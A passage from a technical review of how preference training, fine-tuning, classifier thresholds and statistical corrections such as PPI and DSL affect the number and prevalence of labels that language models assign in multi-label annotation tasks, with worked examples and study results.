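If the project takes a majority vote first, {anger} wins every pair. Let d be the increase in the log odds of {anger} over {anger, sadness} from the reference model to the trained model. The loss is −log σ(βd), which falls as d grows and never reaches a minimum. With β = 0.1, the loss is still 0.31 when the odds are 22,000 times those of the reference model, and further training keeps lowering it as the probability of the minority set, {anger, sadness}, approaches zero. In practice, the model stops changing when training ends, but the loss has no minimum that would keep {anger} at 70%.

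Keeping the disagreement in the data helps, but less than one might expect. Let each annotator's own set beat the other one, so that {anger} wins 70% of the pairs. The average loss is now

−0.7 × log σ(βd) − 0.3 × log σ(−βd)

This has a minimum, at σ(βd) = 0.7. Solving for d gives βd = log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847, and therefore

optimal odds = reference model's odds × exp(0.847 / β)

Training multiplies the reference odds by 2.33 when β = 1 and by about 4,800 when β = 0.1, a common setting. The table shows how often the ideally trained model would choose {anger} if it considered only these two sets.

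| Reference model's share for {anger} | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 58% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 70% | 84% | 93% | 99.99% |

The only cell in the table that matches the annotators is the one with β = 1 and a reference model that was indifferent between the two sets. Other values of β can also match, but each needs an equally specific reference model. With β = 0.5, the reference model would have to choose {anger} 30% of the time, the reverse of the human split, and with β = 0.1 it would have to favour the minority set by about 2,050 to 1. A reference model that already matches the humans gets worse at every β in the table.

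The top row shows the over-labelling model, which starts with an average of 1.8 labels for this text. Ideal training with β = 1 lowers the average to 1.63, still well above the human average of 1.3. With β = 0.1, the average falls to 1.00, so the model under-labels.

Rafailov and colleagues write that a model should be able to recognize a misconception that half of all people believe, but shouldn't state it as true in half of its answers about it. DPO treats a 70% win rate as evidence that one answer is better and shifts the model towards that answer by an amount that depends on β. This makes sense if the minority is wrong, but not if the aim is to reproduce how often annotators add "sadness".

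Label smoothing, which treats each recorded preference as having some chance of being wrong, gives the loss a minimum even when one answer always wins. A smoothing rate of 30% gives the same optimum as the 70/30 split. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that DPO deteriorated when trained on noisy preferences guessed by a simple classifier, unless it used label smoothing. IPO, a variant that aims for a finite gap between the two answers, handled the same data without smoothing. Smoothing keeps that gap from growing without limit in DPO, but the result still depends on β and on the reference model.

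### Fine-tuning on every annotator's answer

SFT has no such dependence. If q is the model's probability for {anger}, and the training data contain every annotator's own set, the average loss is

−0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, wherever the model started. With enough data and a flexible enough model, SFT on individual answers therefore reproduces the human distribution over whole label sets, including the average of 1.3 labels per answer. At the optimum, a model trained with SFT on the majority vote would instead answer {anger} every time.

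The answers also have to be sampled randomly, because greedy decoding would give {anger} for this text every time, even if the probabilities were exactly right at 70% and 30%.

Real training falls short of the ideal because most texts have only a handful of annotators, and several passes over the same examples encourage the model to memorise them. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, fine-tuning also made the probabilities at each step more concentrated. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on a true multi-label task, marking evaluative sentences with overlapping categories such as affect, judgement and appreciation. The model was trained on a single gold standard rather than on individual annotators' answers. It reached high recall on some labels but had low precision throughout, so it applied those labels more often than the reference did. Its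 micro F1 was 0.34, and only about 4% of its label sets were exactly right.

### Preference training on multi-label data

No published experiment appears to measure label counts before and after preference training on a multi-label task, so the evidence on counts is indirect. *Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Li, Sun and Liang, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It describes an entry in a competition on detecting emotions in short texts, where each English text could have any combination of anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

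Li and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B with SFT, then continued with either DPO or SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model and divides each answer's log probability by its length. They made five preference pairs from each training text. The preferred answer was the correct one, and the rejected answer had the values of randomly chosen emotions changed: one emotion in 64% of cases, two in 26%, and more in the rest.

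| | F1, all labels pooled | F1, average over labels |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.827 | 0.806 |
| SFT, then SimPO | 0.748 | 0.741 |

The study calls the pooled figure "macro" and the average over labels "micro", the reverse of normal usage. DPO made practically no difference. SimPO did worse, mainly because the model stopped following the required output format and the software could not read its answers. Li and colleagues attribute this to SimPO's lack of a reference model. On a second task, rating the intensity of each emotion, they report a significant benefit from DPO, but the pooled correlation rose only from 0.845 to 0.846.

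A pooled F1 of 0.827 is possible with anywhere from 30% fewer labels than the reference to 42% more. DPO could therefore have raised or lowered the number of labels without visibly changing the score.

Random changes also leave some difference in label count between the chosen and rejected answers. If a text has one emotion out of five, a random change can add any of four but remove only one. With the average number of changes, about 1.5, the rejected answer contains about 1.9 emotions. A text with four emotions tends to lose some. Rejected answers therefore tend towards the middle of the range, and a model could learn to avoid middling counts. This is a weaker shortcut than "shorter wins", and a small change in the sampling would remove it.

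In *FairPO*, Mondal, Varmora and colleagues (2025) compare individual labels instead of whole sets. Their system is a classifier with a separate score for each label, so it never has to end a list. When it scores a wrong label at least as high as a correct one, a DPO-style loss pushes the correct label above the wrong one, relative to a reference classifier. Otherwise, it uses an ordinary yes-or-no loss. They applied the preference loss to a chosen group of labels while guarding against a large drop in performance on the others. On the COCO photographs, average precision for the rarest fifth of the labels improved by up to 3.44%.

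Comparing labels in pairs avoids the length problem, but it only ranks them, so the number of labels an image receives still depends on the cutoff.

### Two conditions and four classes

In *From Baselines to Preferences*, Arcan (2026) used preference training to classify interviews by signs of anxiety and depression. The model chose one of four classes, from which Arcan derived a yes or no for each condition. Because the classes combine the two conditions, this formally single-choice task is close to multi-label tagging with two labels.

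The study compared DPO with ORPO, which also uses pairs but no reference model, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Each method ran on the original training data and on a version with the classes rebalanced. The figures are for the best run of each:

| Macro F1 | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.247 | 0.349 |
| ORPO | 0.318 | 0.380 |
| KTO | 0.120 | 0.120 |

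The best SFT run scored 0.340 and the best BERT classifier 0.352, both well above DPO on the original data. ORPO's lead after rebalancing comes from picking the best run, so it is less reliable than it looks. ORPO averaged 0.329 in its better configuration, while the tuned BERT classifier averaged 0.337 over the four text lengths in the main comparison.

KTO had a macro recall of exactly 0.25 and a macro precision of 0.079. A four-class model gets these scores if it gives every text the same answer and is right 32% of the time. The published figures don't identify that answer, so KTO may have assigned both conditions to every text or neither condition to any. Either would be a very large error in the label count, but the F1 of 0.120 reflects only poor performance, not whether the model applied too many labels or too few.

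Rebalancing deliberately trains the model on proportions that differ from the human ones, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to count labels. With ORPO, it raised macro F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, but slightly lowered the F1 weighted by class frequency, from 0.604 to 0.597. A model can get better at finding rare combinations while also reporting too many of them. Arcan doesn't publish the totals that would show whether this happened.

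### Predicting the share, or imitating each annotator

The 70/30 problem arises when a model has to produce the annotators' answers in the right proportions. One way to avoid it is to have the model describe the proportions instead. For the text above, "Most annotators would choose anger alone" is correct, so there is no harm in training a model to give that answer every time.

*Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification* (Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2025) uses preference optimization to predict how far annotators agree that a word is hateful. The dataset has about 4,000 example sentences, and three people judged whether a particular word in each was hateful. The model had to say whether all, most, half, few or none of the annotators would call the word hateful. If two of the three did, the right answer was "most". The model chooses only one answer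 per example, so this task can't directly test how many labels a model applies.

For DPO, Loftus and colleagues paired the correct quantifier with a wrong one. They trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, one that had previously had only SFT and one that had also had general preference training, and tested them with ten-fold cross-validation. Macro F1 rose from 0.308 to 0.311 for the preference-trained version and fell from 0.271 to 0.240 for the SFT-only version. Loftus and colleagues conclude that DPO helps instruction-tuned models on this task, but a gain of 0.003 gives little support for that. The preference-trained version improved more on the simpler task of predicting the majority's yes or no, from 0.640 to 0.689, though the SFT-only version scored 0.760 without any DPO. They did not fine-tune a model on the same data with SFT, so the results don't show whether DPO was better than SFT.

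The choice of preference pairs may have limited the models' performance. To keep the contrast clear, each quantifier was always paired with the same wrong one, and "all" was never paired with "most". Training therefore never contrasted a unanimous verdict of hateful with a two-to-one majority for it, and F1 on "all" stayed at or below 0.07. It was that low before training too, so the pairs can't fully explain the low score.

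Another way around the problem is to train one model per annotator. Each person gives one answer to each item, so no model has to reproduce a split between annotators, and the proportions come from counting the answers of all the models. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, built such models for two datasets with four annotators each. In VariErr, an annotator says whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral, and explains why. In R2, an annotator scores how closely two questions match, from −5 to 5, and again explains why. Neither task is multi-label here, because the model gives one label at a time, although the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe treated VariErr as multi-label.

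Chen and colleagues compared three ways of imitating an individual annotator. The first was prompting, and the best prompt contained 50 of the annotator's earlier answers and a written profile of their habits. The second was SFT on 250 to 300 of the annotator's answers. The third, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), trained the SFT model further with a DPO loss (β = 0.1) to prefer the target annotator's response over another annotator's response to the same item. The table shows how often each model gave the same label or score as the annotator it was imitating.

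| | VariErr, Qwen3 4B | VariErr, Llama 3.2 3B | R2, Qwen3 4B | R2, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and examples in the prompt | 54.5% | 41.2% | 41.5% | 27.3% |
| SFT | 63.8% | 51.2% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| CAPO | 62.7% | 51.2% | 45.5% | 46.0% |

SFT produced nearly all of the improvement in labels. CAPO made the explanations easier to recognise as a particular annotator's. When another language model guessed which of the four annotators an output resembled, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 32.8% for Qwen3 on VariErr and from 51.2% to 56.0% on R2. Random guessing would give 25%.

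The pairs should produce roughly this result. On VariErr, Chen and colleagues used only pairs in which both annotators had chosen the same label, so that the model couldn't rely on differences between labels. If the label comes first in the answer, it cancels out of the loss, just as "food" did, and the model learns only from the explanation. The model would learn more about labels from pairs with different labels, but those differences could obscure differences in reasoning. In multi-label tagging, the equivalent choice is between pairs whose answers have the same number of labels and pairs whose answers have different numbers.

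People differ consistently in how many labels they give, as the two annotators of AI incident reports did. A model trained on one annotator's label sets could learn how many that person tends to give, but this approach still needs to be tested. It would require a few hundred items from every annotator, which most projects don't have.

### Rewarding closeness to the distribution

*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the human distribution into the training objective, using reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The model writes out a probability for each class, and the reward is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between those probabilities and the annotators' shares. For a 70/30 split, an answer of 70% and 30% gets the full reward of 1, while an answer of 100% and 0% gets 0.59. The reward is highest when the model's probabilities match the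 human split, regardless of what the model predicted before training.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, with a reward equal to the probability it gave to the majority's answer. That reward is highest when the model gives all its probability to that answer, and the same is true of DPO when the majority's label set wins every comparison. ChaosNLI has 100 entailment judgments for each sentence pair, and the GoEmotions comments are the Reddit comments described earlier.

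| | ChaosNLI, distance | ChaosNLI, accuracy | GoEmotions, distance | GoEmotions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.375 | 60.3% | 0.681 | 36.1% |
| Majority reward | 0.477 | 69.9% | 0.542 | 59.5% |
| Distribution reward | 0.192 | 73.6% | 0.449 | 61.1% |
| Distribution reward, weighted | 0.181 | 76.8% | 0.465 | 60.0% |

On ChaosNLI, training with the majority reward raised accuracy by almost ten points but moved the model further from the human distribution, which accuracy alone would not show. The distribution reward improved both accuracy and the match to the human distribution by a wide margin.

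The last row adds a weight meant to make the model learn more from items on which annotators disagree. According to the paper's formulas, it should have very little effect. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each item, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. All answers to an item have the same weight, so the weight cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant. The exception is an item on which everyone agreed, where the weight is zero, so all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing. About 22% of the GoEmotions comments are like this, and on that dataset the weighted version ended up slightly further from the human distribution. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences between the last two rows may be noise.

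Only GoEmotions began as multi-label data, but Wu and colleagues merged its 28 labels into seven categories and rescaled the annotators' shares to sum to one. Their prompt also requires the model's probabilities to sum to one. The rescaling removes information about how many labels annotators applied, as it did when Inoshita and colleagues used the same dataset.

The reward doesn't need the rescaling. A model could write a separate share for each label, such as 100% for anger and 30% for sadness, and the reward could measure the distance label by label. In this example, the shares add up to 1.3, which is the mean label count. This would be a fairly small change to the method, and it seems more promising than DPO for anyone who cares how many labels a model applies.

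Retraining the model may not be necessary. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) left the models unchanged and fitted a regression to predict human survey respondents' answer shares from the shares the models gave. This improved agreement by 16.3% on average over 15 models, and between one and ten human answer distributions could be enough to fit the regression. The survey questions allowed one answer each, and the method rescales the corrected shares to sum to one. That step would have to be removed before the method could correct the number of labels a model applies.

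## Human values in political texts: what wrong counts do to conclusions

Many researchers tag texts to learn how often a label applies in a collection, or whether it applies more often in one group of texts than in another. Errors in the number of labels directly affect those results.

The ValueEval'24 corpus is well suited to measuring how wrong label counts affect conclusions, because experts labelled all 74,231 of its sentences. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the corpus, which was built from 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos in nine languages. The experts chose from 19 values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human motivation, such as achievement, tradition and concern for nature. For example, a sentence about loud noise harming marine animals has one label, "Universalism: nature", while a sentence arguing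 that an apprenticeship shouldn't close the door to university has two, "Achievement" and "Self-direction: action".

About half of the sentences have no label and only 6% have several, so the mean is 0.58 labels per sentence. The mean is low partly because of the labeling policy. Annotators could give a sentence several values, but they were trained to favor the dominant one in ambiguous cases, and the curators who settled disagreements kept several only where the distinction between them was unclear. The reference labels therefore omit secondary values by design, and a model that adds a reasonable one is counted as over-labeling.

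The nine language teams also had either different labeling habits or very different texts, since they gave at least one value to 30% of the French and English sentences but to 86% of the Hebrew ones. Before curation, agreement between annotators was moderate, with an alpha of 0.486.

### One classifier, four thresholds

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested how well a classifier counts these values. Their main system averages three versions of DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the expert labels, and gives each sentence a separate probability for each value. A threshold then turns each probability into a yes or no.

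They compared four ways of setting the threshold, using labelled sentences that the classifier had not trained on. The first is the default of 0.5. The second is a single threshold for all values, chosen to maximize macro F1. The third, SCut, gives each value its own threshold, chosen to maximize that value's F1.

The fourth method sets a threshold for each value so that the classifier assigns it to the same share of labelled sentences as the experts did. It resembles an older rule called PCut, which ranks the new texts and labels the top ones until the share matches the training data. However, a researcher who applied PCut to manifestos and news separately would get the same prevalence in both. Yeste and Rosso's prevalence-matched thresholds stay fixed, so texts that express a value more often still get more labels.

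| | Macro F1 | Mean label count (experts: 0.58) | A 10-point difference between manifestos and news becomes | A 10-point difference between languages becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.284 | 0.35 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Best macro F1 | 0.335 | 0.74 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Best F1 per value (SCut) | 0.338 | 0.75 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Prevalence-matched | 0.336 | 0.59 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

The last three rows have practically the same F1, but the two F1-based rules give 28–30% too many labels, while the prevalence-matched thresholds come within 1% of the total. A researcher who wants accurate counts can therefore use the prevalence-matched thresholds with practically no loss in F1.

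The surplus follows from the F1 formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). One more label adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator, so it raises F1 on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.335, that is about 17%, so a label that is wrong four times out of five can still improve the score. In Yeste and Rosso's data, 18–20% of the sentences with probabilities around the F1-based threshold had the value, which is close to that 17%.

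Prevalence matching gave a near-perfect total partly because the test sentences come from the same mix of texts as the sentences used to set the thresholds. Assuming, without a classifier, that each value is equally common in both sets gives an average error of 0.27 percentage points per value, compared with 0.21 for the classifier. Within single languages, where the mix differs, the prevalence-matched totals were off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%.

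The last two columns matter more to anyone comparing groups. Differences between languages shrink under every rule. Differences between manifestos and news keep roughly their true size with prevalence-matched thresholds, but only by luck. Explaining why requires the misclassification formula below.

### Language models on the same corpus

Yeste and Rosso also counted the labels of Gemma 2 9B, the best of four small language models in their preliminary tests. Prompted with worked examples, it gave 86% more labels than the experts, or about 1.08 per sentence. Adding a step that first decided whether the sentence expressed any value reduced the excess to 61%. After fine-tuning on the expert labels, the model gave 54% fewer labels than the experts, or about 0.27 per sentence.

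The shortfall after fine-tuning may have the same cause as the shortfall with a threshold of 0.5. Most values are rare and hard to recognise, so even a well-trained model will seldom assign any of them a probability above 0.5, and greedy decoding will usually produce "none".

Some of the extra labels in the prompted versions may be secondary values that the curators dropped, but that can't explain the results for "Stimulation", the value of novelty and excitement. The experts gave it to 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences. Gemma, with the preliminary step, gave it to 1.7% of manifesto sentences and 4.9% of news sentences. Anyone relying on Gemma's labels would conclude that news appeals to novelty more than manifestos do. Gemma must have missed at least three quarters of the manifesto sentences in which the experts considered "Stimulation" a main value. The result comes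 from a single run with one set of examples, though the reversal also appeared without the preliminary step and on other sentences.

Gemma 2 9B is a small model from 2024, and a larger one might count better. The evidence from this corpus is discouraging but limited. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, compared a fine-tuned DeBERTa with three larger language models, which worked zero-shot from one-line definitions of the values. They varied how much of the document the model saw, and whether the prompt also contained two short passages from a collection of 58 definitions, guidelines and contrasts between similar values. These are the macro F1 scores:

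| | Sentence | Sentence and passages | Document | Document and passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base, fine-tuned | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Giving the models the whole document helped DeBERTa but not the larger models, and a tenfold increase in size made little difference. The passages helped every model, but when Yeste and Rosso replaced them with random ones from the same collection, Gemma lost most or all of the benefit, while DeBERTa kept nearly all of it. Gemma apparently needed the right passage for each sentence, whereas DeBERTa benefited from exposure to the definitions during training.

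All three language models date from 2025 or earlier, and the comparison favours DeBERTa, which had learned the corpus's conventions from tens of thousands of labelled sentences. The study also doesn't report label totals. It does show that F1 can rise while the labels on many sentences change, some for the worse. Adding the passages to DeBERTa's input changed the label sets of 46.5% of sentences; 23% of the changed sets became exactly right and 20% stopped being exactly right. In one document, passages about societal security led the model to assign the correct value to one sentence and an extra label to another.

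### From error rates to a corrected share

A short formula connects the errors on single items to the share a researcher reports. Let p be the true prevalence of a label. The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of items without the label that the model labels anyway. The observed share, q, is then

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose the true share p is 6%, TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.10. The model correctly applies the label to 5.4% of all items and wrongly applies it to 9.4%, so q is 14.8%. The model is right on 90% of items, but q is about two and a half times p.

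Longer lists of labels make the problem worse. If a model had these error rates for all 19 values, it would assign 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.52 correct labels per sentence and 0.1 × (19 − 0.58) = 1.84 wrong ones. Its mean label count would be 2.36, about four times the experts' 0.58. False positives distort the counts of very rare labels most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of posts. Even with an FPR of 0.1%, about half of the posts the model flags are false alarms.

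The model over-labels when p is below FPR / (FPR + FNR), where FNR, the false negative rate, is 1 − TPR. Above that point it under-labels. In the example the point is 50%, so the same model with the same error rates would apply a rare label too often and a very common one too seldom.

Skorski and Landowska (2025, *Beyond Human Judgment*) provide realistic error rates for labelling five moral concerns, such as fairness and loyalty, in tweets, news and Reddit comments. They estimated the true labels with a statistical model that weighs annotators by their reliability. On average, three large language models wrongly applied a label to 16.1% of the texts without that concern and missed 19.4% of the texts with it. Human annotators averaged 10.1% and 52.7%. At these rates, the models would over-label any concern that applies to fewer than about 45% of texts. An individual human would over-label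 only concerns that apply to fewer than about 16% of texts and would under-label more common ones.

Solving the formula for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (0.148 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.06, the true share.

The formula also shows why comparisons suffer. If two groups have the same error rates, the FPR term cancels out of the difference between them:

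q₁ − q₂ = (TPR − FPR) × (p₁ − p₂)

Here the factor is 0.8. If the label applies to 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences, the model applies it to 21.2% and 14.8%. Both percentages are far too high, but the difference between them is 6.4 points instead of the true 8.

### When error rates differ between groups

The correction assumes that the model makes errors at the same rates in every group. Suppose the label applies to 6% of sentences in both news and manifestos, but the false positive rate is 0.10 for news and 0.15 for manifestos, perhaps because manifestos use loftier language. The model then reports 14.8% for news and 19.5% for manifestos. A researcher who corrects both with the error rates measured on news gets 6.0% and 11.9%. The correction has increased the false difference between the groups from 4.7 to 5.9 points.

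The classifier wrongly applied "Universalism: concern", which covers equality and justice, to 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without the value, compared with 2.8% of such news sentences. It also found more of the true cases in manifestos (55%) than in news (41%). Across the 19 human values, false positives tended to be more frequent in whichever genre used the value more. These false positives widened the differences between genres and happened to offset the usual shrinkage, which is why the prevalence-matched counts looked right. The correction adjusted for shrinkage that had already been offset, so it turned a true difference of 10.2 points for "Universalism: concern" into 30.4. The versions of the correction that Yeste and Rosso tried inflated genre differences by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9 on average.

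Measuring error rates separately in each group removed this bias on average. But each group had too few labelled sentences to measure the rates precisely, and the corrected figures were so noisy that none of the nine real genre differences was statistically significant.

Averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting labels didn't solve the problem either. After the probabilities were recalibrated for the corpus as a whole, the total was exact, but differences between genres shrank to 66% of their size and differences between languages to 37%. About nine tenths of the sentences used for the recalibration came from news, so it corrected the average across all sentences but not the average for manifestos.

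*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the same weakness when one language model grades the answers of two others. The correction divides any mismatch in error rates by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), so the bias is larger when the grader is worse. On biology questions, the correction produced a confident result with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR for each group before sharing error rates between them.

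Annotators with higher overall accuracy can still produce worse estimates. In a simulated drug trial in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), the drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0. An annotator with random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two more accurate annotators, whose errors fell mainly on one group of patients, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

### Adding a random human sample

A safer approach is to measure the model's average error directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this, known as PPI. For a single share it is very simple:

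corrected share = model's share in all texts − (model's share − human share in a random sample)

Suppose the model gives a label to 14.8% of 10,000 sentences. People and the model then both label another 500 sentences drawn at random from the same source. People give the label to 30 (6%) and the model to 75 (15%). The model's share is 9 points too high in this sample, so the corrected share is 14.8% minus 9 points, or 5.8%. This correction doesn't require the TPR or FPR.

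A researcher can correct the mean label count the same way, by subtracting the mean count gap in the human sample from the model's mean over the whole collection. To correct the count distribution, the researcher can treat "has no label" or "has two or more labels" as a separate yes-or-no label.

PPI is unbiased, but it isn't always more precise than ignoring the model. A variant called PPI++ starts from the human share and gives the model's labels an adjustable weight, λ:

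corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in all texts − model's share in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method, and their formulas give these standard errors for the example, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10:

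| | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correction with error rates estimated from the sample | 1.7 |
| PPI | 1.4 |
| The 500 human labels alone | 1.1 |
| PPI++ with the best weight (λ = 0.34) | 0.9 |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is always more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples. But for a rare label and a model that over-labels this much, both are worse than using the human labels alone. Even with the best weight, 10,000 machine labels add only about as much information as 190 more human labels.

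Design-based supervised learning (DSL) extends the idea to regressions, such as a test of whether left-wing parties appeal to equality more often after accounting for country and year. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it after finding that in a simulation with 90% accurate labels, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. DSL first trains a simple model to predict the human label from the machine label and other known facts about the text. It then gives every text a corrected value:

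corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher selects the text for human labelling. The regression uses these corrected values in place of labels. The method works however biased the machine labels are, provided the researcher knows π and no text has a π of zero. Researchers can therefore give difficult or rare texts a higher π, as long as they still select texts at random. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that the average corrected value equals the PPI estimate if the prediction repeats the machine label and the sample is random.

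### How well the methods do in practice

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared DSL and PPI on four datasets in which humans had labeled every text, including product reviews and German tweets. The machine labels came from BERT, DeepSeek v3, Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They estimated a regression from the machine labels plus a subset of the human labels, measured how far the result was from the regression on all human labels, and repeated this 250 times per setting.

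On average, both methods came closer than using the same number of human labels alone, and DSL did better than PPI at nearly every sample size. But on one dataset, about misinformation, DSL did worse than both PPI and human labels alone, and Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not find out why. They started at 200 human labels because both methods were unstable below that. The outcomes were all yes-or-no labels, so the comparison applies to one label at a time.

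Other results point to similar sample sizes. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) applied PPI to sentiment in video clips, and raising the number of human labels from 80 to 200 cut the spread of one estimate from 3.73 to 0.41.

For the values corpus, Yeste and Rosso used each language's own labelled documents to correct its prevalences. With about 58 documents per language, PPI on recalibrated probabilities detected 86% of the 126 clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for prevalence-matched counts and 74% for the labelled documents alone. With about 22 documents per language, PPI still did slightly better than the counts, but with about six it did worse.

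Correcting for labelling errors can make researchers miss real effects. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) redid 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses. With uncorrected labels, even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. DSL and a similar method brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found the same trade-off with small human-labelled samples. It obtained much narrower confidence intervals by using a larger human-labelled set twice, first to fine-tune a small classifier and then to correct that classifier's labels with DSL.

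What the corrected estimate measures also depends on the human labels. If the sample was labelled under the ValueEval'24 rules, the correction estimates the prevalence of dominant values, however many secondary ones the texts contain. Correcting each language with its own team's labels reintroduces that team's labelling habits, so some of the differences that PPI detected between languages may be differences between teams. If the labels are merely noisy, experts can recheck a random subset. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, use the rechecked labels to add a second correction. In their experiments, this reduced the error by 10–17% compared with using the rechecked labels alone.

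### Right totals, wrong items

None of these methods changes the label on any item. In the PPI example, the corrected share is 5.8%, but the model's label is still on 14.8% of the sentences, so most of the sentences found by searching for that label shouldn't have it. DSL's corrected values can't be used as labels either, because they make sense only when averaged over many texts. If people label one text in 20 and the prediction for a text is 0.36, its corrected value is 13.2 if a person said yes, −6.8 if a person said no, and 0.36 if nobody labeled it.

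A total can be right even without correction when many of the individual labels are wrong. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of tweets as hate speech, the same share as humans did. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, which is about 136 errors of each kind per 1,000 tweets, so the errors cancelled out in the total. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR) was only 0.44, so if the error rates were the same in two groups of users, the measured difference between the groups would be less than half the true difference.

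Correcting each label's prevalence also does not correct how often labels occur together. A researcher who wants to know how often parties appeal to security and tradition in the same sentence has to treat that pair as a separate label and correct its prevalence too. But the 19 values form 171 pairs, and a random sample of 500 sentences from this corpus would contain only about 30 with more than one value, so most pairs would never appear in it.
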